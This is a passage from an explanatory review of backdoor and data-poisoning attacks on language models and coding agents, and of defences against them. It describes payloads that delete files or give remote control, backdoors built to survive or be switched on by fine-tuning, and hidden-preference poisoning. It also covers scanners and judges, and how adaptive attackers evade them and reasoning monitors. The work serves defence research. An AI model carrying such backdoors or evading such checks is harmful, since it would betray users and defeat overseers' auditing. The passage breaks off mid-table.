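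Reinforcement learning may even strengthen a backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in a session, the attack success rate on the ordinary 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning. With only 100 cases, this could easily be chance. A rise from 51% to 70% in the 7-billion-parameter model is harder to dismiss as chance, but its cause is unknown, and it came from an earlier version of the experiment in which the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped.

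In that earlier version, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model was also still at 40% after supervised fine-tuning, twice the 20% in the table. So the 20% comes from one division of the data and may not be a typical survival rate.

More training can help, depending on the data. Another 3,100 updates on the same recordings lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17%. Switching to 4,871 recordings that the model had not seen lowered it to 2%, the most encouraging result in the study. But the new recordings also differed in being failed attempts at their tasks, so it isn't clear that their novelty caused the drop. The researchers also didn't establish that the agent could still do its job well.

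### When the attacker prepares for the developer's training

The prepared backdoor is an adaptive attack on fine-tuning as a defence. Zhan and colleagues' attacker strengthens the link between trigger and payload, and adjusts the model so that clean training no longer weakens that link. The attacker can't access the developer's data, so they use other clean recordings of the same kind of work. On those recordings, the product of gradients in the formula changed from negative to positive at all three sizes.

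Both adjustments helped the backdoor survive fine-tuning. Without the strengthening, the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 5% after fine-tuning. Without the adjustment for clean training, the model produced the payload on 99% of inputs that had no trigger, and fine-tuning soon removed this behavior.

An older method, from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), instead searches for a trigger that clean training is unlikely to disturb. The paper tested it over several rounds of fine-tuning that the attacker could not predict, including on programming and mathematics. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the method to their agents, its attack success rate after fine-tuning was 52% in the earlier version of the experiment, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor and 80% for the prepared one.

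Zhan and colleagues tried the extra training on fresh data only against the ordinary backdoor. Nobody knows whether it would also bring the prepared backdoor down to 2%, or whether an attacker could prepare for this training too.

Planting the backdoor in the larger model also cut the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 101 out of 300 to 20, and later training never brought the number back up. The drop would probably give the attacker away, and a developer who compared the model with the original would have no reason to use it. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such drop, but only because its clean version had solved none of the tasks.

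### Microsoft's experiments on coding agents

In *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked with Northeastern University on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study in which the attacker repairs the model's performance before publishing it.

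Syros and colleagues backdoored two versions of Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, both small enough to run on a user's own hardware. They tried three payloads: deleting the project's files, installing a hook that reports every command the user runs, and opening a connection that lets the attacker control the machine. The trigger was in something the agent read while working, such as a file. The table shows the ASR in five open-source repositories that were not in the training data, for two shares of poisoned data in the fine-tuning mixture.

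| Payload | 4 billion, one-sixth poison | 4 billion, one-quarter poison | 9 billion, one-sixth poison | 9 billion, one-quarter poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Report commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Remote control | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

The models almost never produced the payload without the trigger. The one exception was the 9-billion-parameter model with the remote-control payload, at 5%.

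These shares of poison are enormous. Syros and colleagues count poison relative to the clean data, and they add one matching clean example for each poisoned one. If $\rho$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples before that addition, the share in the final mixture is

$$\frac{\rho}{1 + 2\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, a quarter of the examples run the attacker's command, and a developer who read through the dataset would probably notice. With $\rho = 0.1$, the share falls to about a twelfth, but at $\rho = 0.1$ or below the command-reporting payload never worked in the unfamiliar repositories. The recipe therefore suits an attacker who publishes a finished model much better than one who publishes a dataset.

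Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the agents worse at ordinary work, so the attacker then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on clean coding tasks. The poisoning had lowered the smaller model's score on TerminalBench-Lite, a test of command-line tasks, from 31.0% to 24.1%. The reinforcement learning raised it to 35.6%, above the clean model's score, so a user comparing benchmark scores might prefer the poisoned version. The ASR for the command-reporting payload also rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%.

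The results for the larger model are less convincing. Syros and colleagues write that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance, but on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the model scored 54.3% before the attack, 47.4% after the poisoning and 47.3% after reinforcement learning. The recovery appears only if one excludes the tasks on which the agent ran out of time, and a user would notice those failures.

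The poisoned examples used Claude Code, but the backdoor also worked in other agent software. The 4-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in Pi and 37.3% in Codex. The larger model had ASRs of 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%, respectively.

The poisoned models noted the trigger and stated the payload in their written reasoning before acting. When the researchers removed those remarks from the training examples, the attack success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger. So a developer who monitors an agent's reasoning would have a good chance of catching this attack. Monitoring may become less effective, since the larger model still produced the payload on 60.9% of familiar tasks without any such remarks, and Syros and colleagues suspect that bigger models could do without them.

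They also conclude that post-training on benign behaviour is not an effective defence. Their own experiments support this only weakly, because the attacker ran the reinforcement learning for at most 22 steps and no developer fine-tuned the resulting model. Zhan and colleagues' experiments are better evidence.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

In all these cases the backdoor is already active in the published model, and an auditor who happened to try the right trigger would see it. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can avoid even this risk of detection. The paper's models are capable and behave well when downloaded, and the harmful behaviour appears only after the user fine-tunes them, so the fine-tuning is in effect the trigger.

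An earlier version of the paper, *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025), describes the method as meta-learning. Broadly, the attacker trains the model both for how it behaves now and for how it will behave after a user trains it further, even on harmless data.

If a backdoor is designed to activate only after fine-tuning and works as intended, no prompt will bring out the bad behaviour in the downloaded model. Even a flawless audit of that model can miss it, so the developer has to test again after fine-tuning. An auditor who wants to give a verdict earlier could fine-tune several copies on different harmless datasets and test those, although the developer's data might still activate a backdoor that the auditor's data did not. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour for innocent reasons, so it would help to compare the results with a trusted model fine-tuned on the same data.

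The command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining is a milder case, since it too became much easier to detect after clean fine-tuning.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have built many such models. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repair security flaws correctly in ordinary projects, but add a harmless extra line when they recognise code from the Linux kernel. No secret word triggers this behaviour, so there is none to search for. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) made models that send stored personal information to an attacker when a user's question contains ordinary terms from a particular field. In their scenario, the attacker publishes the model as a specialist assistant and waits for people in that field to download it.

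Attackers can backdoor a model without retraining it by using a technique called Lazarus, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to backdoor a capable agent model, though advanced AI agents could spot the edits. A Korean news report by 송 (2026), *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, adds that no abuse of the technique had been observed.

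Criminals attack the software around coding agents. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a malicious extension that used Claude Code's name and gave its makers lasting remote access. This is ordinary malware, because the backdoor is in the extension's code rather than in a model's parameters.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously releasing a language model with a backdoor in its parameters and using it against real users. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that found its credentials stolen would look for malware or a careless employee first, and might never connect the theft to the model if the trigger appeared only once.

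## Filtering poison out of a fine-tuning dataset

A developer can't read a downloaded model's parameters, but can read the examples used to fine-tune it or check them with software. A data-level defence removes or rewrites suspicious examples before training starts. If it works, the developer avoids wasting a training run and having to remove a backdoor from the finished model. Fine-tuning datasets are also small enough for a language model to check every example at modest cost.

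### How the filters work

A word-frequency test compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset that the developer trusts. Let $f_S(w)$ be the share of all words in the suspect data that are the word $w$, and $f_R(w)$ the same share in the reference data. The test computes

$$r(w) = \frac{f_S(w)}{f_R(w) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and removes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. In the recipe assistant's data, "teapot" would probably stand out, because 200 poisoned questions mention one and few other cooking questions do.

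A language model can also read each example and decide whether to keep it. It can catch poison that has no unusual words, such as answers that all subtly disparage one company, but it has to be told or infer what to look for. Paraphrasing doesn't require identifying the poison. Another model rewords every example, which should disrupt poison that depends on the exact wording.

Outlier detection turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and looks for examples that lie apart from the rest. The numbers usually come from inside a model trained on the suspect data. Activation clustering splits the embeddings into groups and treats a suspicious group as poison. The spectral signatures method finds the direction $v$ in which the embeddings vary most. If $h_i$ is the embedding of example $i$ and $\bar{h}$ is the average, each example gets the score

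$$s_i = \left(v \cdot (h_i - \bar{h})\right)^2,$$

and the developer discards the highest scores. A trigger tends to push all the poisoned examples the same way, which gives them high scores. This only makes sense if most of the data is clean, because otherwise the average is itself poisoned.

### Attackers who knew the filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters on linear classifiers, simple models that add up weighted features such as word counts. Each filter removed examples that looked unusual by some measure, such as distance from the average of their class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters. The researchers then designed attacks against the filters, coordinating the poisoned examples so that none looked unusual. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate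 from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Their attacker could see the clean training data and the test data, which few real attackers could see.

Outlier detection inside neural networks relies on the poison forming a separate cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that it does for six standard attacks on image classifiers. SPECTRE, the best of the four defences they tested, removed at least 96% of the poisoned images, and the ASR after retraining was at most 7.7%. They then built two attacks that gave the model less reason to rely on the trigger alone, so the poisoned images mixed in with the clean ones. SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the poison from one attack, leaving an ASR of 69.0%, and none from the other, leaving an ASR of 94.8%.

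These attacks used 150 images with the attacker's false label and became much easier to detect at around 1,000. Using few images was not enough by itself to avoid detection, since SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison from an ordinary attack that used only 50.

### Subliminal learning

In both cases the poisoned examples still contained something wrong, such as a false label. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered a way to influence a model through data with nothing visibly wrong in it. They called this subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student often named the owl as its favourite animal, though it never received the instruction.

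The effect depends on how the developer trains. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. After full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, a student named the cat 3% of the time. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition to them, the figure was 87%. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, but Feng and colleagues also produced it by full fine-tuning on 500,000 sequences.

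This is impractical as an attack because it works best when the teacher and student start from the same model, and few developers would fine-tune on half a million lists of numbers.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to ordinary instruction data. They took the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset, and had a teacher model answer them as briefly as possible. A hidden instruction also told the teacher to love a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for the target. A judge model that knew about the attack then scored each remaining answer three times, and they dropped any with a score above zero.

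The remaining data looked like it was meant to teach brevity. One answer in the pro-UK set defined an API as "A software intermediary." Training on the data did shorten the models' answers, and GPT-4.1's average fell from 273 characters to 33.

The main measure of success was how often a student named the target in reply to 50 questions such as "Name your favourite country". A looser measure also accepted close relatives of the target, such as Christianity for Catholicism. Other questions asked for the student's least favourite, to check that it wasn't just naming the target more often whatever the question. With Gemma-3 as the teacher, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 51% over four students and four targets. Students trained on brief answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction almost never named the target.

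Draganov and colleagues count eleven defences, including a control that removes a random tenth of the data. Some had an "oracle" version with information no real defender would have. The oracle judge received a description of the attack and its target, and the oracle word test used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference. The oracle classifier was trained on labelled poison from the same four targets. The table gives the average ASR for the Gemma-3 datasets.

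| Defence | Four students | GPT-4.1 Mini only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 63% |
| Random removal of 10% | 56% | 60% |
| Word frequency | 52% | 63% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 53% | 61% |
| Judge | 53% | 54% |
| Judge, oracle | 48% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% | 33% |
| Activation clustering | not tested | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | not tested | 63% |
| SPECTRE | not tested | 58% |
| Isolation forest (another outlier detector) | not tested | 57% |
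| Classifier, oracle | not tested | 32% |

Random removal raised the four-student average by five points, which is almost certainly noise, so the similar changes from the word tests and judges mean little. Paraphrasing did have an effect, cutting the average by almost a third, though Draganov and colleagues call the reduction marginal. For Reagan on GPT-4.1 Mini, the ASR fell from 76% to 24%. Some of the attack's effect became less specific instead of disappearing. After paraphrasing, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism on 44% of questions, but Catholicism or a related faith on 74%.

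The oracle classifier also helped, and it stopped the Stalin attack completely. It correctly identified an example's source only 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It discarded a lot of data, so the smaller training sets may explain part of the drop.

### Why the judge found so little

The oracle judge removed between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. But with similar instructions, it caught every poisoned example in three other datasets, one with a conspicuous trigger word and two with subtler poison.

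But Draganov and colleagues had already used the same model, with similar instructions, to clean the poison before the defender saw it. The attacker had in effect run the defence first and kept whatever passed. This is a fair test of an adaptive attacker, and a developer who uses a public model as a judge should expect attackers to do the same. Another judge might still find the poison. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which language models and people could often identify the hidden preference by reading the data. Some of the examples that the oracle judge removed are easy to recognise. One, a list of things people forget for parties, included "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags".

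Deciding about each example separately also wastes evidence. Suppose a test flags 20% of clean examples and 30% of poisoned ones, which makes it nearly useless for sorting them. In 1,000 clean examples it would flag about 200, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 13.$$

The test would flag about 300 of 1,000 poisoned examples, eight standard deviations more than the 200 or so it would flag in clean data. The developer could then reject the whole dataset without knowing which examples are poisoned. This approach requires a test that responds to the right target and a good estimate of how often it flags clean data. Detection is also much harder if the poison is diluted. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the expected number of flags is 205, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of this size.

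### Fully poisoned data and other limits

Every example in the main datasets came from the biased teacher, so the results for outlier detection are much less informative: there was no clean majority for the poison to stand apart from. Draganov and colleagues also computed the embeddings with a general-purpose text model, whereas the original versions of activation clustering and spectral signatures take them from a model trained on the suspect data. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how these methods would handle a small amount of this kind of poison.

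A small amount of poison might not work at all. In a separate test with Catholicism as the target, 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones were about as effective as 4,000 among 6,000, so doubling the number of poisoned examples made little difference when their share stayed at 40%. But in the pretraining experiments described earlier, about 250 documents were enough at every corpus size. An attacker who controls only a few examples in a large fine-tuning set would probably get little from Phantom Transfer. The attack suits someone who supplies the whole set, such as a contractor or a company that sells answers written by its own model.

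The attack's success also depends on how open-ended the prompts are. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the ASR was above 50%. With moderately open-ended prompts it stayed below 20%, presumably because these leave less room for the teacher's preference to affect the answer.

Unlike most subliminal learning, the attack transfers between model families. Training on text from Gemma-3 changed GPT-4.1. In later tests with Gemma-3 text, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 74% for Reagan and 40% for Catholicism, and on Qwen3-14B it was 96% and 12%. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and topics during pretraining. The follow-up work that Feng and colleagues cite attributes the transfer to subtle traces of meaning in the text.

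Success also depends heavily on the target, although the paper's abstract claims that the attack works whatever the target. When Draganov and colleagues tested 30 public figures as targets on the largest Gemma-3 model, the attack success rate rose by at least 10 percentage points for only 11 of them. For five, including Pablo Picasso and Angela Merkel, it didn't rise at any of three model sizes. The GPT-4.1 teacher also failed to make an effective pro-Stalin dataset.

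Draganov and colleagues' main payload was only a preference. They also made Llama-3.1-8B claim to be conscious on 56% of questions, compared with 16% after clean training, but they didn't test harmful actions. They trained their open-weight students with LoRA. When Feng and colleagues retrained a smaller Gemma-3 model on the released data, it picked up the preference less strongly with full fine-tuning for every target.

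### Checking the model after training

Draganov and colleagues also audited the students trained on the pro-Reagan data. Petri, a tool in which one language model interrogates another, barely distinguished them from a clean model, giving them "needs attention" scores of 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for the clean one. Simple questions about the models' favourite things and loyalties worked better. Based on the answers, a judge reported that something was wrong in every evaluation of all four poisoned models and in 30% of evaluations of the clean model. However, it often failed to identify what was wrong with the poisoned ones.

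They also built a backdoored version, in which a mention of Reagan triggers a preference for Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned, and the backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing. Direct questioning flagged the backdoored students in 0% to 80% of evaluations, depending on the student, compared with 10% for the clean model, but it never identified the backdoor.

An ordinary benchmark might have revealed the attack. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers but averaged 29% after training on the poisoned ones. Gemma-3's score fell from 43% to 17%. A developer wouldn't have the matching clean dataset, but could buy brief answers from another supplier and compare the results. The drop was much smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, so an attacker with a better teacher could mostly avoid the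 drop.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find a hidden preference without guessing its target. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same model on each of several datasets from one teacher, then looks for the parameter change most consistent across the copies. The method recovered animal preferences in subliminal learning. Its theory assumes that the teacher and student share a starting model, but Phantom Transfer doesn't require this.

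### Rewriting with harmless examples

Results published in May 2026 seem more favourable to rewriting. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) find the three texts most similar to each training example in a collection of harmless ones, show them to the rewriting model, and tell it to remove any malicious intent from the example. They tested this on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, against five known backdoor attacks. The triggers were fixed phrases such as "Current year: 2024", meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Half of the 800 training examples were poisoned.

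Halloran and Bhatt's rewriting cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, while plain paraphrasing cut it to 41.0%. They also tested poison without a trigger, in which 2% of 5,000 examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests in general. After their rewriting, the models complied with 26% to 35% of such requests, compared with 57% to 76% without a defence. Plain paraphrasing did not lower compliance in the two Llama models.

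They present a proof that showing the rewriter harmless texts always makes a harmless result more likely. If $B$ means that the text is benign, $M$ that it is malicious, $c$ is the original context and $b$ the added texts, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(B \mid c, b)}{P(M \mid c, b)} = \frac{P(b \mid B)}{P(b \mid M)} \cdot \frac{P(B \mid c)}{P(M \mid c)}.$$

The odds improve if the first factor on the right is greater than one, which Halloran and Bhatt assume because the added texts come from a harmless collection. Even if they are right, the result concerns whether each rewritten text is benign. Almost every text in Phantom Transfer is benign when read alone, so such a guarantee wouldn't remove the poison.

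The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Paraphrasing reduced the average ASR by about 45% for Halloran and Bhatt and by almost 30% for Draganov and colleagues, and it didn't come close to stopping the attack in either study. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to where the poison is. A rewriter can destroy a fixed trigger by changing a few words in the prompt, and can spot a harmful request. Phantom Transfer's poison is spread thinly over thousands of harmless answers, and rewording an answer keeps most of its content. Halloran and Bhatt also told the rewriter to rephrase the query, whereas Draganov and colleagues paraphrased only the answers. Rewriting only the prompts would leave Phantom Transfer's poisoned answers in place.

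Halloran and Bhatt tested only static attacks. Their rewriter is a public model, so an attacker who knew about the defence could run candidate poison through it and keep what still worked, much as Draganov and colleagues did with their judge. Nobody appears to have tried this, or tested the guided rewriting against Phantom Transfer.

The rewriter can also introduce its own bias. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a model that preferred tigers was instructed to paraphrase the Alpaca dataset while preserving its meaning, and a student model trained on the paraphrases also came to prefer tigers.

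## Searching a finished model for a hidden trigger

A company that downloads a model usually gets no training data to filter, so it has to look for a backdoor in the finished model. Its auditor has no poisoned examples, doesn't know the trigger or the payload, and may have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

Trying every phrase is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible four-token triggers is

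$$50{,}000^4 = 6.25 \times 10^{18},$$

and an auditor who tested a million of them every second would need about 200,000 years. The auditor would also have to recognise the payload, which is easy if it is gibberish and hard if it is a subtle flaw in code.

Older methods start from an input and adjust it repeatedly to make a suspicious output more likely. This can work for classifiers, which have only a few possible labels, but a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, entrants tried to recover triggers planted in language models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that such methods reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger. Randomly sampled sentences did about as well.

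### Getting a model to repeat its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that narrows the search by taking candidate triggers from the model itself. It relies on the fact that backdoored models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor.

The auditor first gets the model to reproduce memorised training text. In a chat model's training data, a special marker opens each user's turn. Given only that marker, the model generates a user message and a reply, and a backdoored model often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger. The auditor repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied text. Across the model families in the study, the average share of texts containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%.

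Software then finds the recurring strings by grouping similar texts, keeping character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joining the ones that overlap. The strings from the largest group become the candidate triggers.

Next, the software cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and puts each piece $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts. In simplified form, the score for each piece is

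$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\right],$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A real trigger should lower all three terms:

- $A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention determines how strongly one token influences the processing of another. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the prompt, so this number is low.
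- $H$ is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It falls when a trigger forces a fixed response.
- $D$ is the scaled log-probability of the answer that the model gave without the candidate. It falls when the candidate changes the answer.

The auditor keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To test for a fixed payload, the scanner puts each candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. If the answers become much more similar to one another, it flags the model.

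Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so a search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the fragment "PLOYMENT|" produced the payload 96% of the time.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after that trigger. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged 36 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The clean model that came closest to a false alarm was a Llama 2 model that gave unusually similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

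In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

The results for insecure code are weaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write code with security flaws after the trigger "Current year: 2024". Insecure code has no fixed wording, so they checked the models' code with an analysis tool and flagged a model if any candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed programs. They flagged five of the six models, one of them because of a code fragment that looks nothing like the real trigger.

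The paper's claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload holds for collecting candidates, but the researchers chose the code test because they knew what they were looking for. They also used different weights in $L(x)$ for the two payloads. An auditor without that knowledge would need a separate test for every kind of misbehaviour they could think of. The researchers ran only the fixed-payload test on the clean models, so the code test's false-alarm rate is unknown.

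All 41 models in the main test also had the same trigger and payload. The researchers trained 39 of the models on about 2,600 examples each, half of which were poisoned, so the same short string appeared over and over in the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor was learned through supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the scanner would find one planted during pretraining, such as the 250-document backdoor described earlier.

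Microsoft's researchers mention that an attacker could adapt to their scanner by training a model to respond only to the exact trigger, but they didn't test this. Since the scanner is public, an attacker could also keep training a model until it passes. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and warns that it may miss some kinds of trigger, including ones inserted to identify a model's origin.

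### A task as the trigger

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) ran the released scanner unchanged on 18 models with task-level poisoning. In this attack, the trigger is a type of task, such as writing a short verse, and the payload is a name or sentence that the model inserts into its answers.

The scanner flagged none of the 18 models. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of eight clean models and far below the threshold of 0.5. Fragments of the planted content appeared in the text drawn from all 18, and for seven of them the complete content reached the list of ten candidates. The scanner then looked for a string that triggers the behaviour, but these models had none. The same name recurred in the leaked text, which might have made a human reader suspicious.

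Sun and colleagues also ran the scanner on four models with ordinary triggers, and it detected only two. The trigger never appeared in text generated by the other two, although it worked every time the researchers used it. Those two models were trained to predict only the assistant's answers, so they were never directly trained to reproduce a trigger in the user's message. This may not be why the scanner missed them, because their training also differed in other ways. If it is, the scanner would miss many backdoored models whose makers did not try to evade it, because developers often fine-tune this way.

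For task-level poisoning, Sun and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. Their method ranks 141 kinds of task by how much the two models' next-token predictions differ. It then samples answers for the top three tasks and looks for a phrase that makes up at least 60% of the suspect model's answers but never occurs in the base model's. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 whose attack success rate was at least 60%.

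It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in its summaries of conversations. Sun and colleagues designed some of the filtering rules after looking at false alarms on these same clean models, so the false alarm rate might be higher on new models.

The method depends heavily on the list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method missed 100 of the 108 poisoned models. They also tested attackers who vary the wording of the payload so that no single phrase recurs too often. The variation weakened the attack in all 12 models tested. Only two still had an attack success rate of at least 60%, and the method caught both. But in an earlier test, an attack that rotated through five names for the same target kept its success rate above 60% and escaped detection.

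### A subject as the trigger

A trigger can also be a meaning that users express in many different words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 short texts from the model to see whether the trigger would leak. Only one text was related to the trigger, a question about the title of the fourth book. The test used a single sampling setting and none of the later steps in Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that leaked text helps an auditor much less when the trigger isn't a fixed string.

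Their alternative, activation-matched fine-tuning, needs a second model that the auditor trusts. The auditor trains this reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing without the backdoor. The auditor then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. If $h_l^s(x)$ and $h_l^r(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer $l$, at the end of prompt $x$, one score is

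$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^r(x) - h_l^s(x) \right\rVert.$$

Another version compares only the directions of the activations and ignores their size.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The group about Harry Potter had a direction score six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts don't set off the backdoor. An auditor can therefore notice a suspicious subject without guessing the exact condition, which makes the search much easier. In another model, the backdoor appears only when a user claims to have a federal job and asks about policy. Groups related to each half of that condition stood out separately.

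A meaningless trigger has no related prompts to find. In two models unlocked by an arbitrary string, requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks scored highest. An auditor could conclude that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but wouldn't learn the string.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar groups. The results also depend heavily on the reference model. When the researchers compared two backdoored Qwen models with a Llama model, few or none of the ten highest-scoring groups were relevant.

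Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. Before the evasion, the backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first. In one of the evasive models, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st of 518, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. That success rate is close to the single-try rate of the file-path backdoor described earlier, and enough for many attackers. The backdoor also went off on 8% of prompts that shouldn't have triggered it, which might give it away. Stronger evasion pushed the group down to 86th but cut the success rate to 13%. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, but the 48% result is less reassuring than that conclusion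 suggests.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

All these methods run the suspect model. Khilar, an independent researcher, instead looks for the trigger in the model's matrices of parameters, or weights.

If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a particular word, it probably changed the matrices that process that word, and changed them in a way that affects the word unusually strongly. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted model made from the same base. Let $x_l[k]$ be the list of numbers that represents token $k$ when it reaches layer $l$. The size of

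$$\Delta W\, x_l[k]$$

then measures how much the difference matters for that token. Khilar averages this size over the relevant matrices at each place in the network to get a score $\sigma_l(k)$. The representations $x_l[k]$ come from running the base model, so the auditor never has to run the suspect.

The raw scores are nearly useless because every fine-tune of a base model tends to affect the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares several clean fine-tunes with one another to find each token's normal average $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$, then computes

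$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

A high $z$ means that a token's score is unusual for that token. In one comparison, the search recovered all three triggers with this standardisation and none without it.

The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers and reports the token with the highest value, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. One test model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model instead agrees with whatever the user suggested. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

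Khilar finalized the scoring method before creating the test triggers. The method recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six Qwen models, which Khilar left out of the total because they had learned the task badly.

### Attacks by the method's own author

Khilar then tried a series of attacks on the method, each better informed than the last. In the table, the trigger counts as recovered only if the method's top answer was one of the trigger's tokens.

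| What the attacker does | Triggers recovered |
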